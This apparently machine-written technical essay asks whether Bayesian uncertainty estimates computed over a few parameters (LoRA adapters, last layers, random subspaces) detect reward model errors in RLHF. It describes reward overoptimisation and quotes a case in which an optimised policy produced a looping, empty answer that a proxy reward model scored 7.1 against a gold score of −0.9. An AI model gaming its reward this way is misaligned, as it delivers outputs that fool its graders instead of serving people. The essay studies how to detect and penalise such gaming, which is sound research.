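# Whether Bayesian uncertainty over a few parameters captures the errors of reward models

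## Reward models, their errors and uncertainty over a few parameters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to reproduce their choices. Developers of language models then use it in place of human judges to grade far more answers than people could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The grades contain errors, however, and a language model trained to get high grades tends to drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

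One proposed safeguard is to report a measure of uncertainty with each score. Bayesian statistics gives a principled way to compute this uncertainty, but nobody can carry out the full computation for a network with billions of weights. Most Bayesian methods for large models therefore estimate uncertainty over a small set of weights and treat the others as if their values were certain. This simplification may make little difference, or it may remove the uncertainty that would have helped identify a bad score.

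### From comparisons to scores

The training data are pairs. For a prompt $x$, a judge picks a response $y_w$ over another, $y_l$. The network, with weights $\theta$, gives each response a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests, turns two scores into a prediction:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

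Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, three points 95%, and seven points 99.9%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities. This matters when several reward models are used to check one another. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, explains that their scores can differ by arbitrary constants that look like disagreement, and that a good training loss prevents this by pulling the scores towards zero.

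Developers then optimise against the scores in one of two ways. One is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, measures how far this selection shifts the distribution of responses from the model's own. The usual formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which later work showed to be an upper bound. It gives about 1.8 for 16 draws and about 8.4 for the 12,500 draws per prompt used in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024).

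Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, called the policy in this setting. The policy $\pi$ earns the score of each response it produces and pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for its KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, state the well-known best solution to that trade-off:

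$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent amplifies errors in the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct reward. An error that looks small on a test set of ordinary answers can therefore dominate the output of the optimised model.

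To study this, researchers usually use a larger and better reward model as a stand-in for the truth and call its score the gold reward. They train a weaker reward model, whose score is the proxy reward, for the policy to optimise. Early in optimisation both scores rise. Overoptimisation begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Yang and colleagues report an extreme case from a reinforcement learning run. The prompt was a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The trained model produced a few sentences about transparency and sustainability, without naming a company, and then looped through phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance" until the text broke off. The proxy model gave this response a score of 7.1, and the gold model gave it −0.9.

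### Where reward errors come from

Reward misspecification is any difference between the reward being optimised and what people want. It has several causes, which need to be considered separately because uncertainty estimates are more likely to capture some than others.

The most familiar cause of reward model errors is a shortage of comparisons. A preference dataset covers a tiny part of the possible prompts and responses. Where it contains nothing similar to a given answer, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but score that answer differently. More comparisons of the right kind would resolve the disagreement. Bayesian methods are better suited to this kind of error than to any other, provided that the weights the data leaves undetermined are among those the method allows to vary.

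A reward model can also lack the features it needs. It almost always starts from a pretrained language model, which converts the text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and preference training then learns which of these numbers to reward. If the embedding gives nearly the same numbers to a sound argument and a fluent imitation of one, no choice of weights on top of it can score them differently. Uncertainty about the features, as distinct from the weights on them, is called representation uncertainty. *RewardUQ* offers indirect evidence that features matter. Methods that keep the pretrained network frozen did clearly better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. They did worse than methods that adjust the network's inner layers when both started from a generic model.

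Errors can also come from the labels, or from the formula that links them to a reward. Hahami and colleagues list flattery of the user and padded length among the documented results of optimising a reward model. If the judges favour long answers, each new batch of comparisons reinforces the preference for length, and even exact Bayesian inference becomes more certain of the wrong reward. The Bradley–Terry formula can also mislead, because it assumes that a single reward function explains everyone's choices. If half the judges want brevity and half want detail, the model can become very confident that the two kinds of answer are equally good, although neither group thinks so. Training only on which response was chosen also discards the strength of preference, so a response that 51% of judges favour can carry the same label as one that 99% favour.

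The looping answer about company ethics shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart without looking inside the model. Faulty labels cannot explain it, because the gold model supplied the labels in that experiment. The training pairs came from the language model before optimisation, which presumably seldom looped, so a scarcity of looping examples is a plausible cause. But a small proxy network would produce the same score if its features responded to business vocabulary and hardly at all to repetition.

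### Posteriors, the Laplace approximation and ensembles

Statisticians divide uncertainty in two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing itself, here the fact that two judges, or one judge on two days, may choose differently. For the outcome $Y$ of a comparison $X$, the variance splits exactly:

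$$\text{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\text{Var}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

If two equally plausible settings of the weights both give a response a 50% chance of winning, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the average prediction and total variance are unchanged, but 0.16 of the variance is epistemic. If a reward model reports only its average prediction, its output is the same in both cases. *RewardUQ* points out that under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, the noise is entirely in the judges' choice, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

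The object that holds epistemic uncertainty is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the data $\mathcal{D}$. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to the probability of the data under the weights times a prior:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Ordinary training already finds the peak of the posterior distribution over the parameters. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the training loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, and that the common practice of penalising large weights amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Training does not measure the width of the posterior around that peak.

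The Laplace approximation supplies it after the fact. One takes the trained weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, computes the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss there (the Hessian), and uses a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. Where the loss rises steeply as a weight moves, the data have pinned that weight down and the Gaussian is narrow. Where the loss is flat, it is wide. To get from weights to rewards, one treats the network as linear near the peak. With $g(x,y)$ for the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, the reward then has variance

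$$\Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\; g(x,y)$$

A response counts as uncertain if its score depends on weights that the comparisons don't determine precisely. The approximation covers only weights close to one solution and leaves out quite different weights that might fit the data equally well.

Ensembles go further in that respect. Researchers train several reward models with different random seeds and use the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. An ensemble of $N$ members needs $N$ times the training compute and storage of a single model, as Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Practical ensembles are therefore small, and small ensembles measure spread poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error of a variance estimate from five members at about 71%. It also matters whether the members start from the same pretrained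 network. In a fine-tune ensemble they do, so they differ only through preference training, whereas the members of a pretrain ensemble start from separately pretrained networks and can also differ in their features.

### Letting only a few parameters vary

The obstacle to a full Laplace approximation is the size of its covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) uses Llama2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights and internal vectors of length 4,096. The sizes below follow from the paper's figures, assuming four bytes per entry. The last row also assumes ten directions, an arbitrary choice.

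| What may vary | Parameters | Entries in the full covariance matrix | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 7 billion | 49 billion billion | about 200 million terabytes |
| A rank-8 adapter | about 6 million | 36 trillion | about 144 terabytes |
| The last layer of a scalar reward model | 4,096 | 17 million | 67 megabytes |
| A subspace of ten directions | 10 | 100 | negligible |

A restricted posterior is a posterior over one of the smaller sets, with every other parameter held at its trained value. The calculation therefore gives each fixed weight a variance of zero. Researchers assume this value rather than measure it, because treating all the weights as uncertain would take too much computation. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) states the premise that "only a fraction of the parameter space is actually needed"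 to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

There is a reasonable argument for this premise. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that Bayesian treatment should have a much clearer benefit in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning uses little data while pretraining uses enormous amounts of text. They add that large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly match how often they are right. For reward models, however, the argument depends on the network's features being sufficient for judging answers, and good calibration at predicting text doesn't automatically imply that they are.

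Of the usual ways to restrict uncertainty to a few parameters, using an adapter includes the most parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and fine-tuning changes only those two. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% of that number. Laplace-LoRA, the method of the 2023 paper, puts a Laplace approximation on the adapter weights, and Yang and colleagues later applied it to reward models. Even 6 million parameters are too many for an exact covariance matrix, so the method stores a compressed curvature matrix for each layer and ignores correlations between layers.

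Later methods reduce the number of parameters further. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) places a short vector of random numbers between $B$ and $A$, with eight numbers per adapted matrix at rank 8. This adds only about 1,000 parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, and it allowed the method to be applied to a 32-billion-parameter one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) fits posteriors on Llama2-7B that take between roughly 8,000 and 6.4 million numbers to describe. Both papers report calibration on multiple-choice questions that is competitive with that of larger posteriors. This is encouraging, but such questions put no optimisation pressure on the model.

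Last-layer methods go further still and fix the whole network up to the embedding $z$. The score is then a weighted sum, $r = \theta^\top z$, and only the weights in that sum are uncertain. Here the Laplace approximation takes a form simple enough to read:

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response, $w_i$ is larger for pairs whose two responses get similar rewards from the model, and $\lambda$ comes from the prior. The uncertainty $u$ is high when an embedding points in a direction along which the two responses in a training pair rarely differed. It therefore measures novelty only as the frozen embedding represents it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses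 the same division in a more elaborate reward model, with epistemic uncertainty in the final-layer weights and noise in preferences in a separate random variable.

Subspace methods choose directions in weight space rather than particular weights. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) writes the weights as $\theta = \hat\theta + Pz$, where $\hat\theta$ is a trained solution, the columns of $P$ are a few fixed directions, and only $z$ varies (here $z$ is a vector of coordinates, not an embedding). Random directions take almost no computation to draw, but according to the paper they "contain little information about the model", and on a toy regression problem ten of them gave too little uncertainty away from the data. Directions taken from the path of training did better, and five were enough to improve an image classifier with 36 million weights.

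Finding better directions in weight space can take a lot of memory. One approach collects gradients of the network's output and keeps the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (Flynn, Jantre and colleagues, 2026), the standard version ran out of memory at around 30 million weights, and the approach reached 500 million only by first randomly compressing the weight space.

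Izmailov and colleagues also found that having few parameters makes the posterior overconfident. With the same amount of data and far fewer unknowns, it concentrates too tightly around the best fit. They correct for this with a temperature, a tuned constant that weakens the influence of the data and so widens the posterior.

### What a penalty needs from the estimate

The usual way to act on reward uncertainty is to subtract it. With a constant $k$ that sets the degree of caution, the score for optimisation becomes the predicted reward minus $k$ standard deviations:

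$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x,y) - k\sqrt{\Lambda(x,y)}$$

Some versions subtract a multiple of the variance instead. The penalty doesn't follow from the Bayesian calculation itself. Hahami and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian posterior, one standard way of averaging over the uncertainty adds $\sigma^2/2\beta$ to the mean reward and so favours uncertain responses. Guarding against an adversary who may distort the reward distribution subtracts the same amount. They also stress that the penalty helps only if the variance reflects real epistemic uncertainty.

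If a decent answer to the question about companies scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $k = 3$, its penalised score is 1.1. The looping answer, which scores 7.1, falls below that only if its standard deviation exceeds 2, nearly seven times that of the decent answer. If both answers have the same standard deviation, the penalty lowers both scores equally and the looping answer still ranks higher, however large $k$ is.

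A restricted posterior can therefore fail in two ways. Its standard deviations may be too small everywhere, which a larger $k$ or a higher temperature can correct. Or they may be small on the responses that the reward model overrates, in which case no setting of $k$ helps. Average calibration on ordinary answers can look good in either case, because optimisation selects responses from the extreme upper end of the proxy scores. A test needs to measure, on those selected responses, whether the restricted uncertainty estimate rises where proxy and true reward diverge, and whether it rises as much as the estimate from the full network or from an ensemble.

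## What the mathematics says a restricted posterior can register

Under the Laplace approximation, the full and the restricted uncertainty of a reward both have short formulas, so one can compare them exactly without training anything. With $g$ again for the gradient of a response's score, and $H$ for the precision of the posterior (the inverse of its covariance $\Sigma$), the full variance is

$$V_{\text{full}} = g^\top H^{-1} g$$

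A restricted posterior allows only weight changes of the form $P\mu$, where the columns of $P$ are a basis for the chosen directions and $\mu$ holds the coordinates. If a method lets a subset of the weights vary, each column of $P$ simply picks out one of them. The precision of $\mu$ is $P^\top H P$ and the gradient of the score with respect to $\mu$ is $P^\top g$, which gives

$$V_P = g^\top P\,(P^\top H P)^{-1} P^\top g$$

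### Fixing weights can only lower the variance

Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that $V_P$ never exceeds $V_{\text{full}}$. The proof takes three lines. Write $a = H^{-1/2} g$ and $W = H^{1/2} P$, so that $V_{\text{full}} = \lVert a \rVert^2$. Substituting into the second formula gives $V_P = a^\top \Pi a$ with $\Pi = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$. This matrix satisfies $\Pi^2 = \Pi$ and $\Pi^\top = \Pi$, so it is an orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $W$, and

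$$V_{\text{full}} - V_P = \lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert \Pi a \rVert^2 = \lVert a - \Pi a \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The argument uses only the fact that a projection cannot lengthen a vector, so it holds for any $g$, including the difference between two gradients, which is the $g$ needed for the uncertainty of the difference between two rewards. $V_{\text{full}}$ is also the largest squared change in the score that any weight change can produce while worsening the training objective by half a unit. The variance under a restricted posterior is the same maximum over a smaller set of weight changes.

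The restricted variance is $\cos^2\varphi$ times the full variance, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $a$ and the subspace. If this angle were the same for every response, each restricted standard deviation would be the full one times a constant, which the factor $k$ in the uncertainty penalty could absorb. But $a$ depends on the response, so two responses with the same full variance can have different restricted standard deviations, and multiplying both by the same number never changes their order. Multiplying the whole covariance by a temperature $T$ doesn't change the order either, since it has the same effect as multiplying $k$ by $\sqrt{T}$.

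### A reward with two weights

Suppose the reward depends on two features, the quality of the content and the amount of list formatting, and the prior has precision 1 for each weight. The score is linear, so $g$ is just the pair of feature values. Here $H$ is the Bradley–Terry Hessian from the last-layer formula, which adds one term to the prior precision for each comparison. For responses that differ by $d$ in their features, the term is the second derivative of the loss $-\log\sigma(d^\top\theta)$:

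$$w\,d\,d^\top, \qquad w = \sigma(d^\top\theta)\,\big(1-\sigma(d^\top\theta)\big)$$

Now suppose the training set contains about 500 pairs that differ by one unit in quality and never in formatting, and the fitted quality weight is 1. Each pair has $w \approx 0.2$, so together they add about 100 to the quality entry and nothing to the formatting entry, which gives $H = \text{diag}(101, 1)$.

The table gives the variance of the reward for a plain answer with features $(1, 0)$ and a list-heavy answer with features $(1, 3)$.

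| Training pairs | What may vary | Plain answer | List-heavy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never differ in formatting | Both weights | 0.0099 | 9.01 |
| Never differ in formatting | Quality weight only | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Never differ in formatting | Format weight only | 0 | 9.00 |
| Never differ in formatting | Both weights, in equal step | 0.0098 | 0.157 |
| Differ in both; judges biased towards lists | Both weights | 0.0099 | 0.099 |

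With a prior centred on zero and no evidence about formatting, training leaves the format weight at zero, and the model gives both answers a score of 1. If people take off a point for each unit of list formatting, the second score is three points too high. The full posterior has a standard deviation of 3.0 for the second answer, so this error is only one standard deviation. With only the quality weight uncertain, the standard deviation is 0.1 for both answers, so a penalty based on uncertainty lowers both scores equally. Weakening the influence of the data doesn't help, because it raises the variance equally for both answers, up to 1 with no data at all.

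The restricted posterior over the format weight alone has the same number of parameters as the one over the quality weight, but it recovers 99.9% of the full variance. The number of uncertain parameters is therefore little help in judging how much variance a restricted posterior recovers unless we also know which parameters they are.

But the figure of 9.00 comes entirely from the prior. With a prior precision of 0.1 instead of 1, it would be 90. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, note that practitioners often tune the prior variance after training, separately from the weight decay used to train the network. They warn against making it as large as possible, because that also makes the model underconfident on ordinary data. Where the comparisons carry no information, the variance from even a full posterior is therefore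 the chosen prior variance multiplied by a measure of how strongly the response's reward depends on the undetermined weights, though it can still rank responses usefully.

Fixing a weight also distorts the uncertainty of the weights that remain free. Suppose the better answer in every training pair has one more unit of quality and one more unit of list. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights, and

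$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full variance for the plain answer is 0.50, since nobody can tell how much of the judges' approval was for quality. With the format weight fixed, the variance is 0.0099, about fifty times smaller, because all the evidence is now attributed to quality. This is likely to happen with reward models because length, formatting and quality often go together in real answers.

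Keeping only the diagonal of $H$, a common way to make a large matrix manageable, produces the same 0.0099 even though it treats both weights as uncertain. The inequality compares two posteriors that share one $H$, and practical estimates for whole networks rarely meet that condition. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, give an example from bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. On three datasets, a method with uncertainty over the last layer made better choices than one with uncertainty over every weight. The second method's matrix was too large to use, so they kept only its diagonal, which they suggest may explain its worse result.

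The last row of the table shows an error that no choice of directions would reveal. If the training pairs do vary in formatting, and the judges are biased towards lists, then $H = \text{diag}(101, 101)$ and the list-heavy answer has a variance of 0.099 under the full posterior. The format weight is positive and precisely determined. The Hessian does not depend on whether the judges were right, because swapping the two responses in a pair changes the sign of $d$ but leaves $dd^\top$ unchanged. Reversing every label in the dataset would flip the sign of every weight in a linear model of this kind and leave its uncertainties unchanged.

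### Choosing the directions

For any single response, one direction is enough, because setting $P = H^{-1}g$ in the formula for $V_P$ gives $V_{\text{full}}$ exactly. In the example, this direction is $(0.0099, 3)$, which lies almost entirely along the format weight. For a whole set of inputs, Faller and Martin show that the best $s$-dimensional subspace comes from the $s$ leading eigenvectors of the full covariance of the predictions, mapped to directions in weight space using $H^{-1}$ and the gradients.

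The formula is hard to use directly because it requires knowing the inputs in advance, as well as $H^{-1}$. Faller and Martin instead use a sample of the training inputs and an approximation of $H^{-1}$ that is practical to compute. On an image classifier with 12,458 weights, 120 directions found this way reduced the calibration error to 0.010, from 0.041 without any Bayesian treatment. Selecting the 120 largest weights instead gave 0.040, and selecting the 1,000 largest gave 0.038. They conclude that constructing the subspace well often matters more than adding dimensions.

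One of their comparisons tested a reasonable rule, which was to keep the weights with the largest posterior variance. It failed on every regression dataset, at every size they tried, because the resulting posterior gave the predictions zero variance. The likely explanation is dead weights, which have almost no effect on the output and made up as much as 93% of one of these networks. The data cannot determine a weight that has no effect, so its posterior variance stays as large as its prior variance, and a rule based only on variance picks it first. The data must leave a useful direction uncertain, and moving along it must change the score.

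The inequality can be used to compare subspaces when the full variance can't be computed. Of two subspaces under the same $H$, the one with the larger total variance over a set of inputs comes closer to the full posterior's total. Faller and Martin found that this ranking usually agreed with a direct comparison where they could make both. For a reward model, though, the inputs that matter are the responses that optimisation will produce, and a sample of training responses may contain nothing similar. A subspace that is nearly optimal for the training data can therefore miss the direction in which the optimised policy moves.

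### What an adapter, a last layer and a random subspace keep

Yang and colleagues write the whole weight matrix of an adapted layer as $W_0 + BA$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the score with respect to this matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient is $B^\top G$ with respect to $A$ and $GA^\top$ with respect to $B$. The adapter's variance depends on $G$ only through these two products.

For example, if a rank-1 adapter for a two-by-two matrix has $B = (1, 0)^\top$ and $A = (1, 0)$, then $B^\top G$ is the top row of $G$ and $GA^\top$ is its left column. Neither product includes the bottom right entry. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the missing entries form, in suitable coordinates, a 4,088 by 4,088 block, or 99.6% of the matrix.

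That figure makes adapters look worse than they are. The missing block connects inputs that $A$ does not respond to with outputs that $B$ does not affect. The remaining blocks include every connection from any input to the eight output directions of $B$, because a change in $A$ could make that connection. So an adapter can give a high variance to a response with unfamiliar internal activations, even if $A$ did not respond to such activations during training. This only requires that $B$'s output directions influence the score, which training presumably ensures. The variance from the adapter weights is zero only if both products vanish in every adapted layer. A partial loss of variance is much more likely, and its size will differ between responses. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues put uncertainty only on a short vector between $B$ and $A$, which keeps much less. Their method keeps one number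 per unit of rank, which is only the top left entry in the two-by-two example.

With a last-layer method, the gradient is the embedding $z$, so two responses with the same embedding get the same variance, even if their texts differ. Responses with similar embeddings get similar standard deviations. Because the precision is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, the standard deviations of two responses can differ by at most $\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda}$. If a sound argument and a fluent imitation have embeddings 0.1 apart, and $\lambda = 1$, their standard deviations differ by at most 0.1. A full posterior does not have this limit. Two responses with the same embedding can have different gradients with respect to the inner layers, because a small change in those layers might give them different embeddings.

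Random subspaces lose variance in another way. A subspace spanned by $d$ random orthogonal directions in a $D$-dimensional space keeps, on average, a fraction $d/D$ of the gradient's squared length. This is because no direction is favored, so the average projection matrix is a multiple of the identity, and since its trace is $d$, that multiple is $d/D$. For ten directions in a network with 7 billion weights, the fraction is about 1.4 billionths.

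If that were the only loss, a scale factor could correct most of it. The share kept varies from response to response by roughly $\sqrt{2/d}$ in relative terms, which is 45% for ten directions but under 5% for a thousand. Curvature is the bigger problem, because a random direction nearly always mixes weights that the data determine with weights that they do not, and the determined part keeps the posterior narrow along the whole direction. For example, the direction in the fourth row of the earlier table is half format weight, yet it recovers less than 2% of the list-heavy answer's variance because moving along it also changes the quality weight.

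Counting directions makes the same point at full scale. Each comparison adds one term $w\,dd^\top$ to the precision, and such a term affects a single direction, so $n$ comparisons determine at most $n$ directions. *RewardUQ* uses a training set of about 62,000 pairs. Together with the parameter counts for a 7-billion-weight model, that gives the following:

| What may vary | What the variance depends on | Directions that 62,000 comparisons must leave undetermined |
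|---|---|---|
| Every weight | The whole gradient | Nearly 7 billion |
| A rank-8 adapter | $B^\top G$ and $GA^\top$ in each adapted layer | About 5.9 million |
| The last layer | The embedding | Possibly none |
| Ten random directions | Ten random projections of the gradient | Almost certainly none |

Adapters are much closer to the full network than to the other two methods in their number of undetermined directions. Many of these directions have no effect on any score, so the counts don't measure quality. But a posterior with no undetermined directions narrows everywhere as data accumulate, including on responses unlike anything in the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues corrected this overconfidence with a temperature, which widens the posterior again but doesn't restore the missing directions.

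### Distance from the data

A good uncertainty estimate should grow as a response moves away from the training data, a property known as distance awareness. Last-layer variance has it, in a sense, since doubling the embedding doubles the standard deviation. Kristiadi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about classifiers with two classes. Their networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. As one multiplies the input of an ordinarily trained network of this kind by a larger and larger number, its confidence tends to 100%. A Gaussian distribution over all the weights holds the confidence below a limit. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough for a guarantee of the same form:

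$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the last-layer weights, $\Sigma$ is their covariance, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that being "just a bit Bayesian" is enough to overcome this kind of overconfidence.

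But the limit can be extremely close to 100%. In the two-weight example, with $m = (1, 0)$ and $H = \text{diag}(101, 1)$, scaling up the plain answer brings the confidence to within about one ten-millionth of certainty, because the data determined the weight in that direction. Scaling up the list-heavy answer brings it only to 63%. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), sets the stricter standard that a model should ideally give every class the same probability far from the data, which is 50% for two classes.

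As an embedding is scaled up, the predicted reward and its standard deviation grow in the same proportion. In a penalised reward, the penalty therefore exceeds the predicted reward either at every scale or at none. It does so for the list-heavy answer when $k$ is above 0.33, but for the plain answer only when $k$ is above 10.

It is doubtful how much of the theorem applies to language models, because a text cannot be multiplied by a thousand and most current models normalise the final embedding, which keeps its length within narrow bounds. A last-layer method must therefore rely on the embedding changing direction when the text becomes strange. The looping answer about company ethics reads very differently from any normal answer, but if its embedding is close to theirs, the method treats it as familiar.

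### A theorem for the last layer of a reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, offer a theoretical case for trusting the last layer. Their method, AdvPO, trains a policy against the most pessimistic reward function within a confidence region. They argue that pretraining on huge amounts of text produces embeddings that generalise well, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data, so the final weights are where the uncertainty lies. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability $1-\delta$,

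$$|r^* - \hat r| \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{e^\top M_D^{-1} e} + \text{const}$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward of a response, $\hat r$ the learned one, $e$ the response's last-layer embedding, and $M_D$ a matrix built from the embeddings in the preference dataset. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel, a matrix of similarities between the network's gradients at different inputs, is positive definite. Zhang and colleagues take the square-root term, times $b$, as their uncertainty. They leave out the constant because it is the same for all responses.

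The constant holds everything that the embedding gets wrong. The proof follows Xu and colleagues in writing the true reward as

$$r^* = e^\top \phi^* + \phi_0^\top\, \nabla_w e\,\big|_{w_0}\,(w^*-w_0)$$

The first term is the best that ideal last-layer weights $\phi^*$ can do with the learned embedding. The second corrects for the inner layers, whose weights start at $w_0$ and would have to be near $w^*$ to represent the true reward. The lemmas do not show that this correction vanishes at infinite width. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the bound on $w^* - w_0$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a network of width $m$, but the bound on the gradient grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so the width cancels from their product.

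More importantly, although the bound on the correction is constant, the correction itself contains the gradient of the embedding at the particular prompt and response, so it can be negligible for an ordinary answer and large for a strange one. Leaving it out of a comparison between responses assumes that representation errors are about equally large everywhere, which is the point in dispute. Xu and colleagues prove that the effect of representation errors fades as the network gets wider, but they also assume that the embedding's gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, a condition that Theorem 3.1 does not include. They also work with a fixed list of inputs, whereas an optimised policy can produce any text.

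A flawed embedding also biases the last-layer weights. Suppose people give one point per unit of quality and one per unit of list formatting, the embedding contains only quality, and the better answer in each training pair has one more unit of both. The fitted quality weight will be close to 2, because it reflects both effects. With 1,000 such pairs, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the correct value of 1 is about ten standard deviations away. Xu and colleagues include a term for this bias in their confidence region. Zhang and colleagues derive theirs from a result on generalised linear models. That result assumes that the features determine the preference probabilities exactly, so their region has no term for the bias.

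The matrix $M_D$ raises a separate problem, which would remain even with a perfect embedding. It adds up single responses, while the Bradley–Terry Hessian adds up differences. Writing $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ for the two embeddings in a pair, with $d_i = e_i^+ - e_i^-$ and $s_i = e_i^+ + e_i^-$, one can split it exactly:

$$M_D = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(e_i^+ e_i^{+\top} + e_i^- e_i^{-\top}\big) = \lambda I + \tfrac12\sum_i d_i d_i^\top + \tfrac12\sum_i s_i s_i^\top$$

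The last sum counts what the two responses have in common as evidence, but a comparison carries no information about that. The matrix is right for a bandit problem, because the algorithm observes a reward for the embedding of each option it picks. A judge who prefers one answer to another gives information only about the difference between their rewards.

Suppose 500 pairs come from prompts that ask for lists. Both responses in each pair have a formatting value of 3, but one is half a unit above average in quality and the other half a unit below. The format entry of $M_D$ is $1 + 1{,}000 \times 9 = 9{,}001$. The corresponding entry of the Hessian is 1, since no pair differs in formatting. If the policy later produces answers with a formatting value of 6, they differ from the training answers by 3. The standard deviation for that difference is 3 under the Hessian and 0.032 under $M_D$, about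 95 times smaller, before applying the factor $b$.

A larger $b$ would not fix this, because it would multiply every response's uncertainty, including those that $M_D$ gets right. Zhang and colleagues choose $b^2$ from the values 1, 5, 10 and 15 in their experiments. The proof doesn't justify the matrix either. It requires the error in the last-layer weights, measured in the norm that $M_D$ defines, to stay below $b$, but in the example an error of one in the format weight already has a norm of 95. Each further pair of the same kind increases that norm without providing any information about the error. These problems don't contradict the experiments, in which the estimate did rise with the gap between proxy and gold reward, but the theorem doesn't explain that result.

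$M_D$ also leaves out the weights $w$, which never exceed one quarter and fall quickly as a comparison becomes one-sided. When one response leads by seven points, the pair's weight is about 1/275 of a tie's. *RewardUQ* uses the matrix of differences but omits the weights too, because they change with every model update and would make active learning computationally demanding. Without the weights, an obvious comparison counts no less than a close one.

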